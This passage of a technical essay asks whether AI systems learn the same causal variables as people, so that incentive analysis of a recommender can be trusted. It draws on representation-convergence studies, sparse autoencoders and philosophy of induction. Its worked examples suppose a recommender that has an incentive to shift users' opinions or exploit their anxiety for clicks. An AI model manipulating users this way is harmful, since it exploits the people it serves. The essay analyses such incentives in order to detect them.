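Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why similarity scores can rise as models get larger without any real agreement between them. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, and measures that use all the distances at once can give a substantial score to unrelated vectors when they have many dimensions. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of getting a high score by luck.

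To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. Let $\tau$ be the score that only about 5% of these shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, if $\tau$ is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

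Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a measure that compares all the pairwise similarities together. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near which others, but not on the distances between them.

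The agreement on neighbours is also coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one neighbour in 125. With so many pictures, the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. So vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues say the shared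 categories are to be expected when the models' training data overlap. Incentive analysis often needs finer distinctions than these categories provide, such as the one between trust and unearned trust.

Some of these conclusions are still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they corrected the scores at a fixed layer instead, the direction of the trend did not change, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also questioned *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reports agreement on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. About 88% of the links the trees shared joined an input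 to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the neighbour score.

Measured agreement also depends on the data. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with vision stopped rising among recent language models when they ranked the models by reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend with detailed captions written by people. The correlation between agreement and general knowledge was 0.66 with these captions and 0.46 with the noisier Wikipedia ones. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59. Agreement did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability. The best vision and language pairs scored a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of models of the same kind.

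### What a perfect score would leave open

Suppose two networks agreed perfectly, with one describing each user by $A$ and $B$ and the other by $P = A + B$ and $Q = A - B$. For any two users, with $\Delta$ for the difference between them,

$$(\Delta P)^2 + (\Delta Q)^2 = 2(\Delta A)^2 + 2(\Delta B)^2.$$

Every distance is $\sqrt2$ times as large, so every user has the same neighbours and the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1. CKA is also 1, because it ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Yet in the coin example, $P$ and $Q$ had control incentives that $A$ and $B$ lacked. In the crude recommender, the same re-description turns $R$ and $O$ into $O + R$ and $O - R$. $O - R$ is $O'$, the variable that hid the incentive to change opinions.

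Theoretical support for the hypothesis has the same gap. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that the networks' solutions coincide up to a rotation if two kinds of data depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This is strong agreement for most purposes, but an incentive analyst needs to rule out a rotation.

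Two networks can also give the same verdicts without having similar geometry. If one network multiplies $A$ by 100, a user's nearest neighbours in that network depend almost entirely on $A$, and the score can fall sharply. The verdicts stay the same because they don't depend on how each variable is scaled.

### Translating between models

Similar geometry may still help an analyst label an unfamiliar system's variables. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text vectors from one model to another without any text that both models had processed. Their method, vec2vec, trains translators in both directions through a shared space, with three main requirements:

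- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

Jha and colleagues then checked whether each translated vector was closest to the target model's vector for the same text, out of 8,192 candidates. For pairs of models whose raw vectors had almost nothing in common, this was true between 82% and 100% of the time. The translations also revealed information about the texts. For example, the researchers guessed a tweet's topic by comparing its translated vector with the target model's vectors for the topic names.

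Vec2vec can compute a translation between some ordinary text models, which the natural latent theorems do not show to be possible, and *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations. But vec2vec's translators learned from questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and they did much worse on medical records, where accuracy was 60% for one pair of models and 1% for another. An analyst would most want a translation for what an AI system knows and people do not, which is probably far from the translator's training data. Vec2vec also translates whole vectors, so it does not determine which directions within them are separate variables.

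### Features inside language models

Sparse autoencoders do try to find individual variables. They approximate a network's internal vector $h$ by a sum of a few features,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the $z_i$ are zero for any given input. This preference for few active features can rule out a rotation. If $A$ is active in some texts and $B$ in others, describing a text takes one active feature with $A$ and $B$, but two with $P$ and $Q$.

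The preference is not enough to determine the features, because repeated training runs find some different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its match was close both in what activated it and in the direction it stood for. In a small language model, Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42% of 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run, and many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations. An analyst who examined only one run could therefore find a sensible-looking list of variables and not notice that others were missing.

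The size of an autoencoder also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder usually made it more accurate, so it had been missing information. But a larger autoencoder's features can still be split further. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, a feature for Albert Einstein split into features for science, fame and Germany, among others. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

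Combined features could mislead an incentive analysis. Suppose a recommender can affect a user's mood but not their political leaning, and only mood affects clicks. With separate variables, the diagram admits a control incentive on mood but none on leaning. A large autoencoder might instead have four features, one for each combination of mood (upset or calm) and leaning (left or right). The posts affect all four features, and all four help predict clicks, so the analyst could wrongly conclude that the system has an incentive to change people's politics. The features are also mutually exclusive, which Kenton and colleagues advise against.

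Later results are more encouraging about some features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run had a 75% chance of closely matching one in another run. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and autoencoders were different, and the test compared only the features' directions. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5% of runs. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features only to about 8%.

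Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the network's internal space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. In the terms of causal representation learning, the autoencoders had recovered the plane as a block but not the individual features in it.

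Removing unstable features affected the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. This is reassuring if the goal is to explain most of what a model does, but less so for a safety case, because unstable features were also rarer, and a rarely used way of influencing people could still matter. A stable feature could also be wrong, since every run is biased towards sparse descriptions and could produce the same error.

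### Concepts that depend on the task

All these runs had the same training objective, whereas a person and an AI system may have different goals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to analyse representations in terms of the tasks they serve. Experiments on people give some evidence that tasks matter.

*Learning what matters* (Shin and Gerstenberg, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments on whether people's causal models leave out details that are irrelevant to the task. In the first, 482 people saw dark or light cubes and cylinders on a machine and predicted whether each object would switch it on. For some people only the shape mattered, and for others only the colour. After their last prediction, they got a surprise question about which of the four objects they had just seen.

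The researchers expected that people who had learned that shape mattered would tend to misremember a dark cube as a light cube, not as a dark cylinder. The results were as follows:

| Condition | People | Did mistakes favour the relevant feature? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trials, no feedback on the last | 118 | Yes ($p = 0.01$) |
| 16 trials, feedback on the last | 124 | Same direction, not significant ($p = 0.06$) |
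| 2 trials | 120 | No significant difference ($p = 0.6$) |
| 16 trials, both features relevant | 120 | No significant difference ($p = 0.26$) |

People who had only two trials remembered the object correctly more often than those who had 16 trials and one relevant feature. Practice apparently taught people what to ignore. But someone who remembered only answering "on" might also have picked an object that fitted that answer.

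The second experiment, with 359 people, avoided this problem. A block slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions, with a finish line between the second and third. People predicted whether the block would cross the line, then had to say exactly where it would stop. When the right answer was position 2 or 3, an estimated 90% of mistakes were still on the correct side of the line. The figure was 73% after only four practice trials, although Shin and Gerstenberg had predicted no preference for the correct side after so little practice.

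Another group saw essentially the same videos, but with the finish line between positions 3 and 4. People who misplaced a block that stopped at position 2 now tended to choose 3 over 1, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The preference was weaker for blocks that stopped at position 3, where 59% of mistakes were on the correct side of the line and the uncertainty range included 50%.

These results are compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows different minds to select different concepts from a shared pool. The first experiment also offered only shape and colour, so it could not have detected someone using a blend of the two. But the results are a problem for an analyst who hopes a system's variables will match their own. A recommender rewarded for clicks has no obvious reason to distinguish two states of mind in a user that lead to the same clicks, even if one is distress.

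### Agreement about interventions

None of these studies tested whether different systems agree on what would happen if someone changed one variable in the world. Removing a feature from GPT-2 intervenes on the network, so it shows what the network uses to predict the next word, but not what would happen to a user whose opinion changed.

The mathematical argument of Huh and colleagues cannot fill this gap, because their formula gives the same value when $a$ and $b$ are swapped. It could not distinguish the two sites described earlier, one where the recommender learned users' leanings and one where it created them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which studies systems that predict the results of actions, describes convergence in such systems as largely unexplored.

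Matching verdicts require both the same individual variables, up to relabelling and rescaling, and the same predictions about what follows from changing each one. Agreement about the results of actions is not enough, because $P$ and $Q$ can predict them as well as $A$ and $B$ do. Researchers could test directly whether systems meet both requirements by training several on a device with known variables, such as the light tunnel, and comparing their variables and their predictions for interventions that were not in the training data.

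## Arguments that no choice of variables is privileged

Several systems might learn the same variables and agree about every intervention only because they share a bias, such as one toward sparse descriptions, so their agreement would not show that those variables are really there in the world. Philosophers call a choice of variables for describing a world a carving. A carving is privileged if the world makes it the correct one, whatever the describer's purposes. There are several arguments that no carving is privileged. If they are right, there are no correct nodes for a causal influence diagram that a learner could find, however much data it had.

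### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best-known of these arguments in 1955. In the version given by *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), an object is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain future time $t_0$ and it is green, or if nobody observes it before $t_0$ and it is blue. The argument has three steps:

1. Every emerald that people have examined is green. Since they examined it before $t_0$, it is also grue.
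2. Observations support two generalisations equally if both fit all of the observations.
3. So the observations support "all emeralds are grue" as well as they support "all emeralds are green", although the two disagree about emeralds that nobody sees until after $t_0$.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial because its definition mentions a time, since the definitions can be reversed. Let "bleen" mean blue before $t_0$ and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as grue before $t_0$ and bleen afterwards, and then the definition of "green" would mention a time.

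Appealing to what would have happened in other circumstances does not favour "green" over "grue" either, because each side can describe those circumstances in its own terms. Most people think that an emerald they have examined would have been green even if nobody had looked at it, but a believer in grue thinks it would still have been grue, and therefore blue.

Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in how people already classify things. Evolution might explain why people share this way of classifying, since recognising green things was useful to our ancestors. But a machine with a different history might classify things differently.

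A recommender's variables can have the same problem. For example, a variable could equal the user's trust as long as the site shows only the kinds of posts it showed during testing, and the user's mood once it shows any other kind. All the test data about trust are also data about this variable, so they cannot alone establish which of the two a network has learned. We could exclude grue by forbidding definitions that mention a time or a test period, but a solution also has to handle the mixtures $P = A + B$ and $Q = A - B$, which mention neither and created a false incentive in the coin example.

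### Translations that survive experiments

Experiments might seem to offer a way out, since causal variables have to predict the results of interventions as well as fit past observations. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, starts from a result of Spirtes that suggests otherwise. Two particles have positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ on a line, and each stays where it is unless somebody moves it. The same system can be described by

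$$y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + 2x_2.$$

These mixtures also keep their values unless somebody changes them. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so $y_1 = 7$ and $y_2 = 8$. Moving the first particle to 0 changes both mixtures, to 3 and 6. Setting $y_1$ to 4 and leaving $y_2$ at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4.

The argument is that every experiment and result can be stated in both descriptions, and that the two always make the same predictions. Since evidence can favour one description only where their predictions differ, no evidence favours either. Eberhardt extends the result to linear causal models in general, then examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help in choosing between descriptions.

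One could prefer the variables that our actions change one at a time, but which variables those are depends on the actions available. For particles, this criterion favours their positions, as does the reply from physical locality. Spirtes points out that a drug might change a patient's total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds. For someone who had only that drug, the criterion would favour the sum and the difference as variables.

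Simplicity gives a clearer answer in some cases. Spirtes considers a system where $A$ is pure noise, $A = e_A$, and causes $B = 3A + e_B$, with the two noises independent. If we replace $A$ and $B$ with $y_1 = 2A + B$ and $y_2 = A + 2B$, the equations become, once the system has settled,

$$y_1 = y_2 - n_1, \qquad y_2 = \tfrac43 y_1 + \tfrac13 n_2,$$

where $n_1 = 2e_A + e_B$ and $n_2 = e_A + 2e_B$. The single arrow from $A$ to $B$ has become a loop, and the noises are now correlated. When Spirtes wrote, he knew of no provably reliable method for learning a graph with both features. Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues have since developed a procedure that allows for loops and hidden common causes together, according to their 2013 abstract on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page. The mixtures are therefore harder to work with, but a learner could still use them.

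A learner that prefers simple graphs finds the right variables only when the real causal graph is the simple one. Here it would choose $A$ and $B$, which is right if the world really contains one arrow. But a user's mood and opinions might influence each other according to the equations for $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the learner would then replace them with two mixtures joined by a single arrow.

### The ugly duckling theorem

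A learner could instead group together situations that are alike and make a variable out of each grouping. The ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe published in the 1960s, challenges the idea that some things are more alike than others. It takes its name from Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the argument in three premises:

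1. Any two distinguishable things satisfy the same number of predicates in common, whichever two things they are.
2. There is a property for every predicate.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they do not.

It follows that everything resembles everything else to the same degree.

The first premise is a matter of counting. Consider four users of a site: Ana is calm and left-leaning, Ben is calm and right-leaning, Cleo is upset and left-leaning, and Dev is upset and right-leaning. If we treat predicates that are true of the same users as one predicate, there are $2^4 = 16$ of them, because each user can either satisfy a predicate or not. Exactly four are true of both Ana and Ben:

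- the one true of just those two, which is "calm"
- the one true of those two and Cleo
- the one true of those two and Dev
- the one true of everybody

Four predicates are true of both Ana and Ben, four of Ana but not Ben, four of Ben but not Ana, and four of neither. Ana and Ben therefore share a third of the 12 predicates that apply to at least one of them. The count is the same for every other pair. Even Ana and Dev, who differ in both mood and political leaning, are both "matched", meaning either calm and left-leaning or upset and right-leaning. With $n$ distinguishable things instead of four, each pair shares $2^{n-2}$ predicates.

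Some philosophers reject the second premise. David Armstrong, for example, held that there are no properties of the form "A or B". He accepted "calm and left-leaning" as a property, provided that "calm" and "left-leaning" are properties and somebody is both. But "calm" is logically equivalent to "calm, or calm and left-leaning", so his rules would exclude "calm" as well. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that under these rules each thing has at most one property. Any two different things then share no properties, which again makes every pair equally alike.

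David Lewis held that a small number of properties are natural, and that physics has a short list of the fundamental ones, such as mass and charge. This privileges some variables for describing particles. But Blumson objects that everyday things do not usually resemble one another in these respects, and a user's opinions are not on the list. Defining opinions in terms of particles and preferring the variable with the shorter definition would hardly help, because any such definition would be enormously long, and replacing the user's opinion $O$ with $O' = O - R$, which hid an incentive in the crude recommender, would add only one subtraction.

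Blumson rejects the third premise and gives properties different weights. In the simplest version, a few properties count fully and the rest don't count. The table gives the share of properties Ana has in common with each of the others under three choices of which properties count.

| Pair | All 16 predicates count | Only mood and leaning count | Only mood and match count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
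| Ana and Cleo | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ana and Dev | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Lewis took the weights to be objective degrees of naturalness, while Goodman took them to be degrees of importance, which vary with people's interests. Blumson does not decide between them. He prefers graded weights and argues that logic puts some limits on them. For example, "calm and left-leaning" should count at least as much as "calm". But logic does not determine whether "red or orange" counts more than "yellow or purple". The theorem therefore shows that judgements of similarity need weights, but not that all weights are equally good. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem.

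The choice of variables can affect incentive verdicts. Mood, leaning and match each divide the four users into two pairs, and any two of these variables identify a user. Suppose a site's posts determine a user's mood, 70% of users lean right whatever the site shows, and the site gets one click from each right-leaning user and none from the others, so the posts make no difference to clicks. If the analyst describes users by mood and leaning, neither variable has a control incentive.

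Suppose the analyst now describes users by mood and match, with arrows from posts to both variables and from both variables to clicks. Changing a user's mood without changing the match also switches the user's leaning. If the site always shows the same kind of post, giving mood the value it would have had under the other kind reduces expected clicks from 0.7 to 0.3. Mood therefore has a control incentive in this diagram, although it is the same variable as before. Spirtes argues more generally that whether an action changes one variable alone depends on which other variables are in the model.

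The incentive on mood disappears if the analyst draws an arrow from mood to match instead of from posts to match. The site's logs fit both diagrams. An experimenter could change people's moods in some other way and check whether match changed too. But a believer in the first diagram could answer that the experimenter had intervened on both mood and match. Jørgensen and colleagues warn about this kind of circular defence.

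### Theories that fit the same observations

W. V. Quine made a more general argument, about whole theories. A theory goes beyond the observations that support it, so two theories could imply all the same observations and still contradict each other. A theory's variables are part of the theory, so if observations cannot determine which theory is true, they may not determine the right variables either.

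In 1975 Quine proposed treating some pairs of conflicting theories as one theory in two wordings. For example, swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics produces a theory that contradicts the original, since it puts molecules inside electrons, but implies the same observations.

By that standard, the coin example with $A$ and $B$ and the same example with $P$ and $Q$ are also one theory in two wordings. The verdicts about incentives then do not contradict each other, because changing $P$ while the decision stays the same is the same as changing $B$ in the other wording. An analyst makes a mistake only by concluding that the agent, which cannot change $B$, has something to gain.

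This answer works only when one theory is a translation of the other. Eberhardt's *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013) gives an example in which more than one causal structure remains possible after every available experiment. He concludes that experiments have to be combined with substantive assumptions about the causal structure. If two such structures implied different incentives, the analyst would have to defend the assumption used to choose between them.

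### Summaries for different purposes

The usefulness of a summary depends on what people want to know. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, builds this into a definition. An abstraction is a small set of summaries that people use to answer certain questions about a system. Let $p(x)$ be the true distribution of the system's states and $a$ the abstraction. Let $m(a)$ be the distribution that fits $a$ and assumes as little else as possible. If question $Q_i$ has weight $p(Q_i)$, the abstraction's overall error is

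$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p(Q_i)\, D\big[\,Q_i(p(x)) \,\big\|\, Q_i(m(a))\,\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far the answer from the abstraction is from the true answer. The best abstraction changes with the questions. A model of a block sliding down a frictionless slope may be good enough for predicting the block's speed, but it is useless for predicting how warm the block gets.

A thought experiment turns this into an objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two AI systems play a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white, and can change the colour of any square. One earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other earns them for black squares in the middle and white squares around the edge. If both have too little memory to treat every square separately, the first would probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and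 the second "edge" and "middle". Their senses, memory and board are the same, so the difference comes from their goals.

One reply is that the systems would learn each other's concepts if they played on the same board, because each would need to predict the other's moves. A single summary can also serve several purposes. For example, the number of black squares in each of the four regions where the two divisions overlap is enough to calculate both scores. The board is also an unusually favourable case for the objection because its squares do not affect one another. There are about 34 billion ways to divide it in two, and a suitable scoring rule could make any of them useful. In a gas, collisions wipe out most details, so far fewer summaries remain useful for prediction. For similar reasons, Millidge expects many systems to have abstractions that help with many different questions.

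Even with gases, however, people have to make choices. To calculate a gas's entropy in classical physics, physicists divide the possible positions and velocities of its molecules into cells, then count the cells compatible with the measured state. Classical theory doesn't determine the cells' size. This choice is fairly harmless, because halving the size of every cell adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the differences between entropies unchanged.

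The choice of what to measure matters more. Suppose a partition separates two gases that an experimenter cannot tell apart. When someone removes the partition, the experimenter records no increase in entropy. A second experimenter, who has a membrane that lets only one of the gases through, records an increase and could have used the mixing to do work. Each description is adequate for what its user can do. A capable AI system might be like the second experimenter, with ways of influencing people that the analyst's variables cannot describe.

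Once someone has chosen a question, the facts can still strongly favour one choice of variables. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), for example, gave a program detailed measurements of wind and sea temperature across the equatorial Pacific, but no information about past climate events. The program grouped the measurements according to how wind and temperature patterns were related, and it found El Niño and La Niña, unusual climate states that scientists already knew. Grouping temperatures alone did not reveal El Niño, nor did grouping wind and temperature patterns together while ignoring how one depended on the other. The data determined the groups once the researchers had chosen the region, the measurements and the relationship of interest.

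### Variables as a reference frame

The 2023 discussion about the violet cube, in the comments on the working group's introduction to causality, was partly about whether human variables are privileged. The commenter first objected that the introduction left out the observer, which has to divide the world into parts and work out what would have happened otherwise. An AI system might do this differently from a person.

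The reply, apparently from one of the post's authors, was that variables are like a reference frame, and that causal claims within that frame are objective once people agree how to measure and set each variable.

The commenter answered that the frame is still subjective, even if people mostly share it. The observer is also part of the system, so the way an observer divides up the world can change what happens in it. In the story, the sensor missed the painted cube and the grass died. If the gardener had been responsible for switching on the sprinkler, the cube would have fooled the gardener instead.

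The apparent author accepted that causality depends on the frame, but replied that the same confusion can arise in any language, so causal models are no worse than English in this respect. People may expect more of causal models because they look like something you could connect directly to a computer program. The commenter was more worried about superintelligent systems than the apparent author was.

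The comparison with English is fair but only somewhat reassuring, because people usually discover misunderstandings from their consequences, such as dead grass, whereas incentive analysis is supposed to identify a problem before it causes harm. The comparison with reference frames is more helpful. In physics, observers moving at different speeds disagree about lengths and times but agree about some quantities, including the speed of light. Similarly, different choices of variables might produce different descriptions of users but the same conclusion about the recommender's incentives.

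### Verdicts that agree across carvings

An analyst could therefore work without a privileged set of variables. The analyst would list acceptable sets, find the variable in each that represents the concern, and treat a verdict as settled if it is the same for all of them.

The crude recommender shows how this could work. The posts are $R = D$, the user's later opinion is $O = R + \varepsilon$, and clicks are $U = O$. Suppose the candidates for "the user's opinion" are the variables $O_c = O - cR$ for different values of $c$. Then

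$$O_c = (1-c)R + \varepsilon, \qquad U = cR + O_c.$$

The best policy chooses $D = 1$. Giving $O_c$ the value it would have had under $D = 0$ reduces utility by $1 - c$.

| $c$ | Variable | Loss of utility | Control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | $O + 0.3R$ | 1.3 | Present |
| 0 | $O$ | 1 | Present |
| 0.5 | $O - 0.5R$ | 0.5 | Present |
| 1 | $O - R$ | 0 | Absent |

If every value of $c$ is acceptable, the verdict is not settled, because $c = 1$ gives a different verdict from all the other values. If the analyst accepts every invertible mixture of variables, almost nothing about individual variables is likely to be settled. The verdict on all the variables as a single block would still hold, but it would show only that the recommender has a reason to influence something. The method is useful only if there is a good reason to exclude some choices of variables.

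The grue and particle examples show that fitting the data is not a strict enough condition to single out one set of variables. Requiring well-defined interventions, as Dong discusses, excludes total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but it doesn't exclude every misleading mixture of variables. Requiring naturalness or simplicity reopens the dispute about weights.

A more promising condition is that people specify how they would measure what worries them. Suppose they choose a questionnaire whose answers depend only on the user's opinion, $O$, and random error. The posts don't help to predict the answers once we know $O$, but they do if we know only $O - R$, so $O - R$ is not an acceptable stand-in for what the questionnaire measures. The analyst can check this from data without deciding which variables are natural.

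People might also accept a second questionnaire, on which users tend to repeat what they have just read, so that the answers follow $O + 0.3R$. They may have no principled way to choose between the two questionnaires. But the recommender has a control incentive on both variables, and on every variable $O_c$ between them, so people can conclude that it has a control incentive on users' opinions without deciding exactly what an opinion is.

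The variable $O - R$ represents the opinion the user would have had without any influence from the posts. The site cannot change that opinion, so "absent" is the correct verdict for someone who is worried about it. In this example, the carvings disagree because "the user's opinion" covers two different concerns.

In his work on judging what caused an event, Halpern uses another test that could help the analyst decide which choices of variables are acceptable. He looks for two stories that fit the same model but that people judge differently. If he finds them, the model has left out something relevant, and he adds variables to tell the stories apart. For example, a diagram containing only posts and clicks fits both a site that gets clicks by informing people and one that gets them by distressing people. Anyone who judges the two sites differently should reject the diagram until it includes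 distress.

These conditions still rely on human judgement, so they do not identify a naturally privileged set of variables. They do make the judgement easier to examine. People decide what they want to protect and how they would recognise it, and data can then rule out variables that fail to track it. Showing that an agent has no control incentive remains harder than showing that it has one, because a single acceptable choice of variables under which the incentive appears is enough to cast doubt on the finding.

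These tests also cover only situations that someone has observed or imagined. Two questionnaires may agree about every kind of post a site has shown so far but disagree about a new kind, just as the gardener's eye and the sensor might have agreed about every cube until someone mixed the paint.

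## Environments that keep producing new variables

New kinds of post keep appearing on social media sites. Users invent them, engineers add features, and people use both in ways nobody intended. A causal influence diagram that contains every relevant variable this year may therefore lack one next year, even if nobody disputed the original choice of variables.

### What makes an environment open-ended

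Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer, who watches a system produce one item after another and tries to predict the later items from the earlier ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable:

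- It is novel if, for every $t$ and every $T > t$, there is a later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.
- It is learnable if $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$.

Suppose an analyst studies a site until the end of January. Novelty means that for every later month, there is a month after it that the analyst would find harder to predict. Learnability means that studying the site through February would have improved the analyst's predictions for every month from March on.

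An environment can be large and complex without continuing to produce new variables. A television that shows random noise hardly ever repeats a picture, but once the observer has learned that the noise is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the observer always sees something new, but the old channels don't help to predict the next. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, an agent that trains in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, where novelty still begins to plateau after about a month of training.

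Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. It is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could not learn from the designs, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, which would not find them new. Similarly, a site could be open-ended for an analyst but not for an AI system that already understands the site's users better.

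Open-endedness in this sense does not require new variables at the most detailed level. Hughes and colleagues count the successive versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as open-ended for human players. Yet 361 points, each empty, black or white, are enough to describe any arrangement of stones, and only the patterns worth noticing changed. The nodes of an incentive diagram are more like those patterns than the points, because a node such as "user opinions" summarises a great many details.

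Environments that keep producing new variables are a problem for methods that assume a fixed number of latent variables and one mixing function. Suppose a learner has used two quantities in a site's logs to recover the slant of the posts and the slant of users' opinions. The site then adds voice rooms, and users' sense of belonging starts to affect both logged quantities. In general, no method can recover three unrestricted continuous variables from two numbers. If the logs contained more quantities and the mixing were linear, the learner could at least detect that the data now vary in an extra direction.

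The new feature might instead change how opinions show up in the logs. Say a logged quantity used to equal the opinion $O$ but now equals $O/2$, because half of each user's reactions have moved to the voice rooms. A learner that assumes the mixing function is unchanged would estimate that posts now influence opinions half as much. Lippe acknowledges in *Causal Representation Learning across Multiple Environments* that in real settings the causal structure and the observation function often both change, and describes work on such settings as ongoing.

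### Three gaps in a recommender's diagram

How much a missing variable matters depends on where it belongs in the diagram. In the crude recommender, posts are $R = D$ and opinions are $O = R + \varepsilon_O$. If posts also affect the user's mood, $M = R + \varepsilon_M$, and clicks are $U = O + M$ rather than $O$, an analyst who has never thought of mood would describe clicks as $U = O + R$ plus noise. In both models, the best policy chooses $D = 1$, and giving the opinion the value it would have had under $D = 0$ lowers utility by one unit. The analyst therefore reaches the correct conclusion about opinions but none about mood, and the only sign that a variable is missing is the unexplained direct arrow from posts to clicks.

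This relies on mood not affecting opinions. If mood affects both opinions and clicks, leaving it out gives them a shared source of noise, which the models of Everitt and colleagues do not allow. Suppose $O = M + \varepsilon_O$ and $U = M$, so that opinions have no effect on clicks. If the noise terms are Gaussian with equal variances, $U = \tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 O$ plus independent noise fits the logs exactly. The analyst would then find a control incentive on opinions that does not exist.

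Leaving out a common cause can also hide a response incentive. Suppose half of a site's users are anxious. Anxious users click only on alarming posts, and the others click only on calm ones. Late at night, 90% of anxious users browse the site, compared with 10% of the others. The recommender can observe browsing time but not anxiety. An analyst who leaves out anxiety draws an arrow from browsing time to posts and another from posts to clicks. In this diagram, browsing time gives no further information about clicks once the posts are fixed, so the graphical test indicates no response incentive on browsing time.

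In fact, the recommender gets clicks 90% of the time if it shows alarming posts to people who browse late and calm posts to everyone else, but 50% if it ignores browsing time. Every optimal policy therefore responds to browsing time and, through it, to anxiety. The analyst could discover the mistake from the logs, because among users who saw alarming posts, those who browsed late clicked far more often. But adding an arrow from browsing time to clicks would still leave the diagram without a node for anxiety, which is probably the greater concern.

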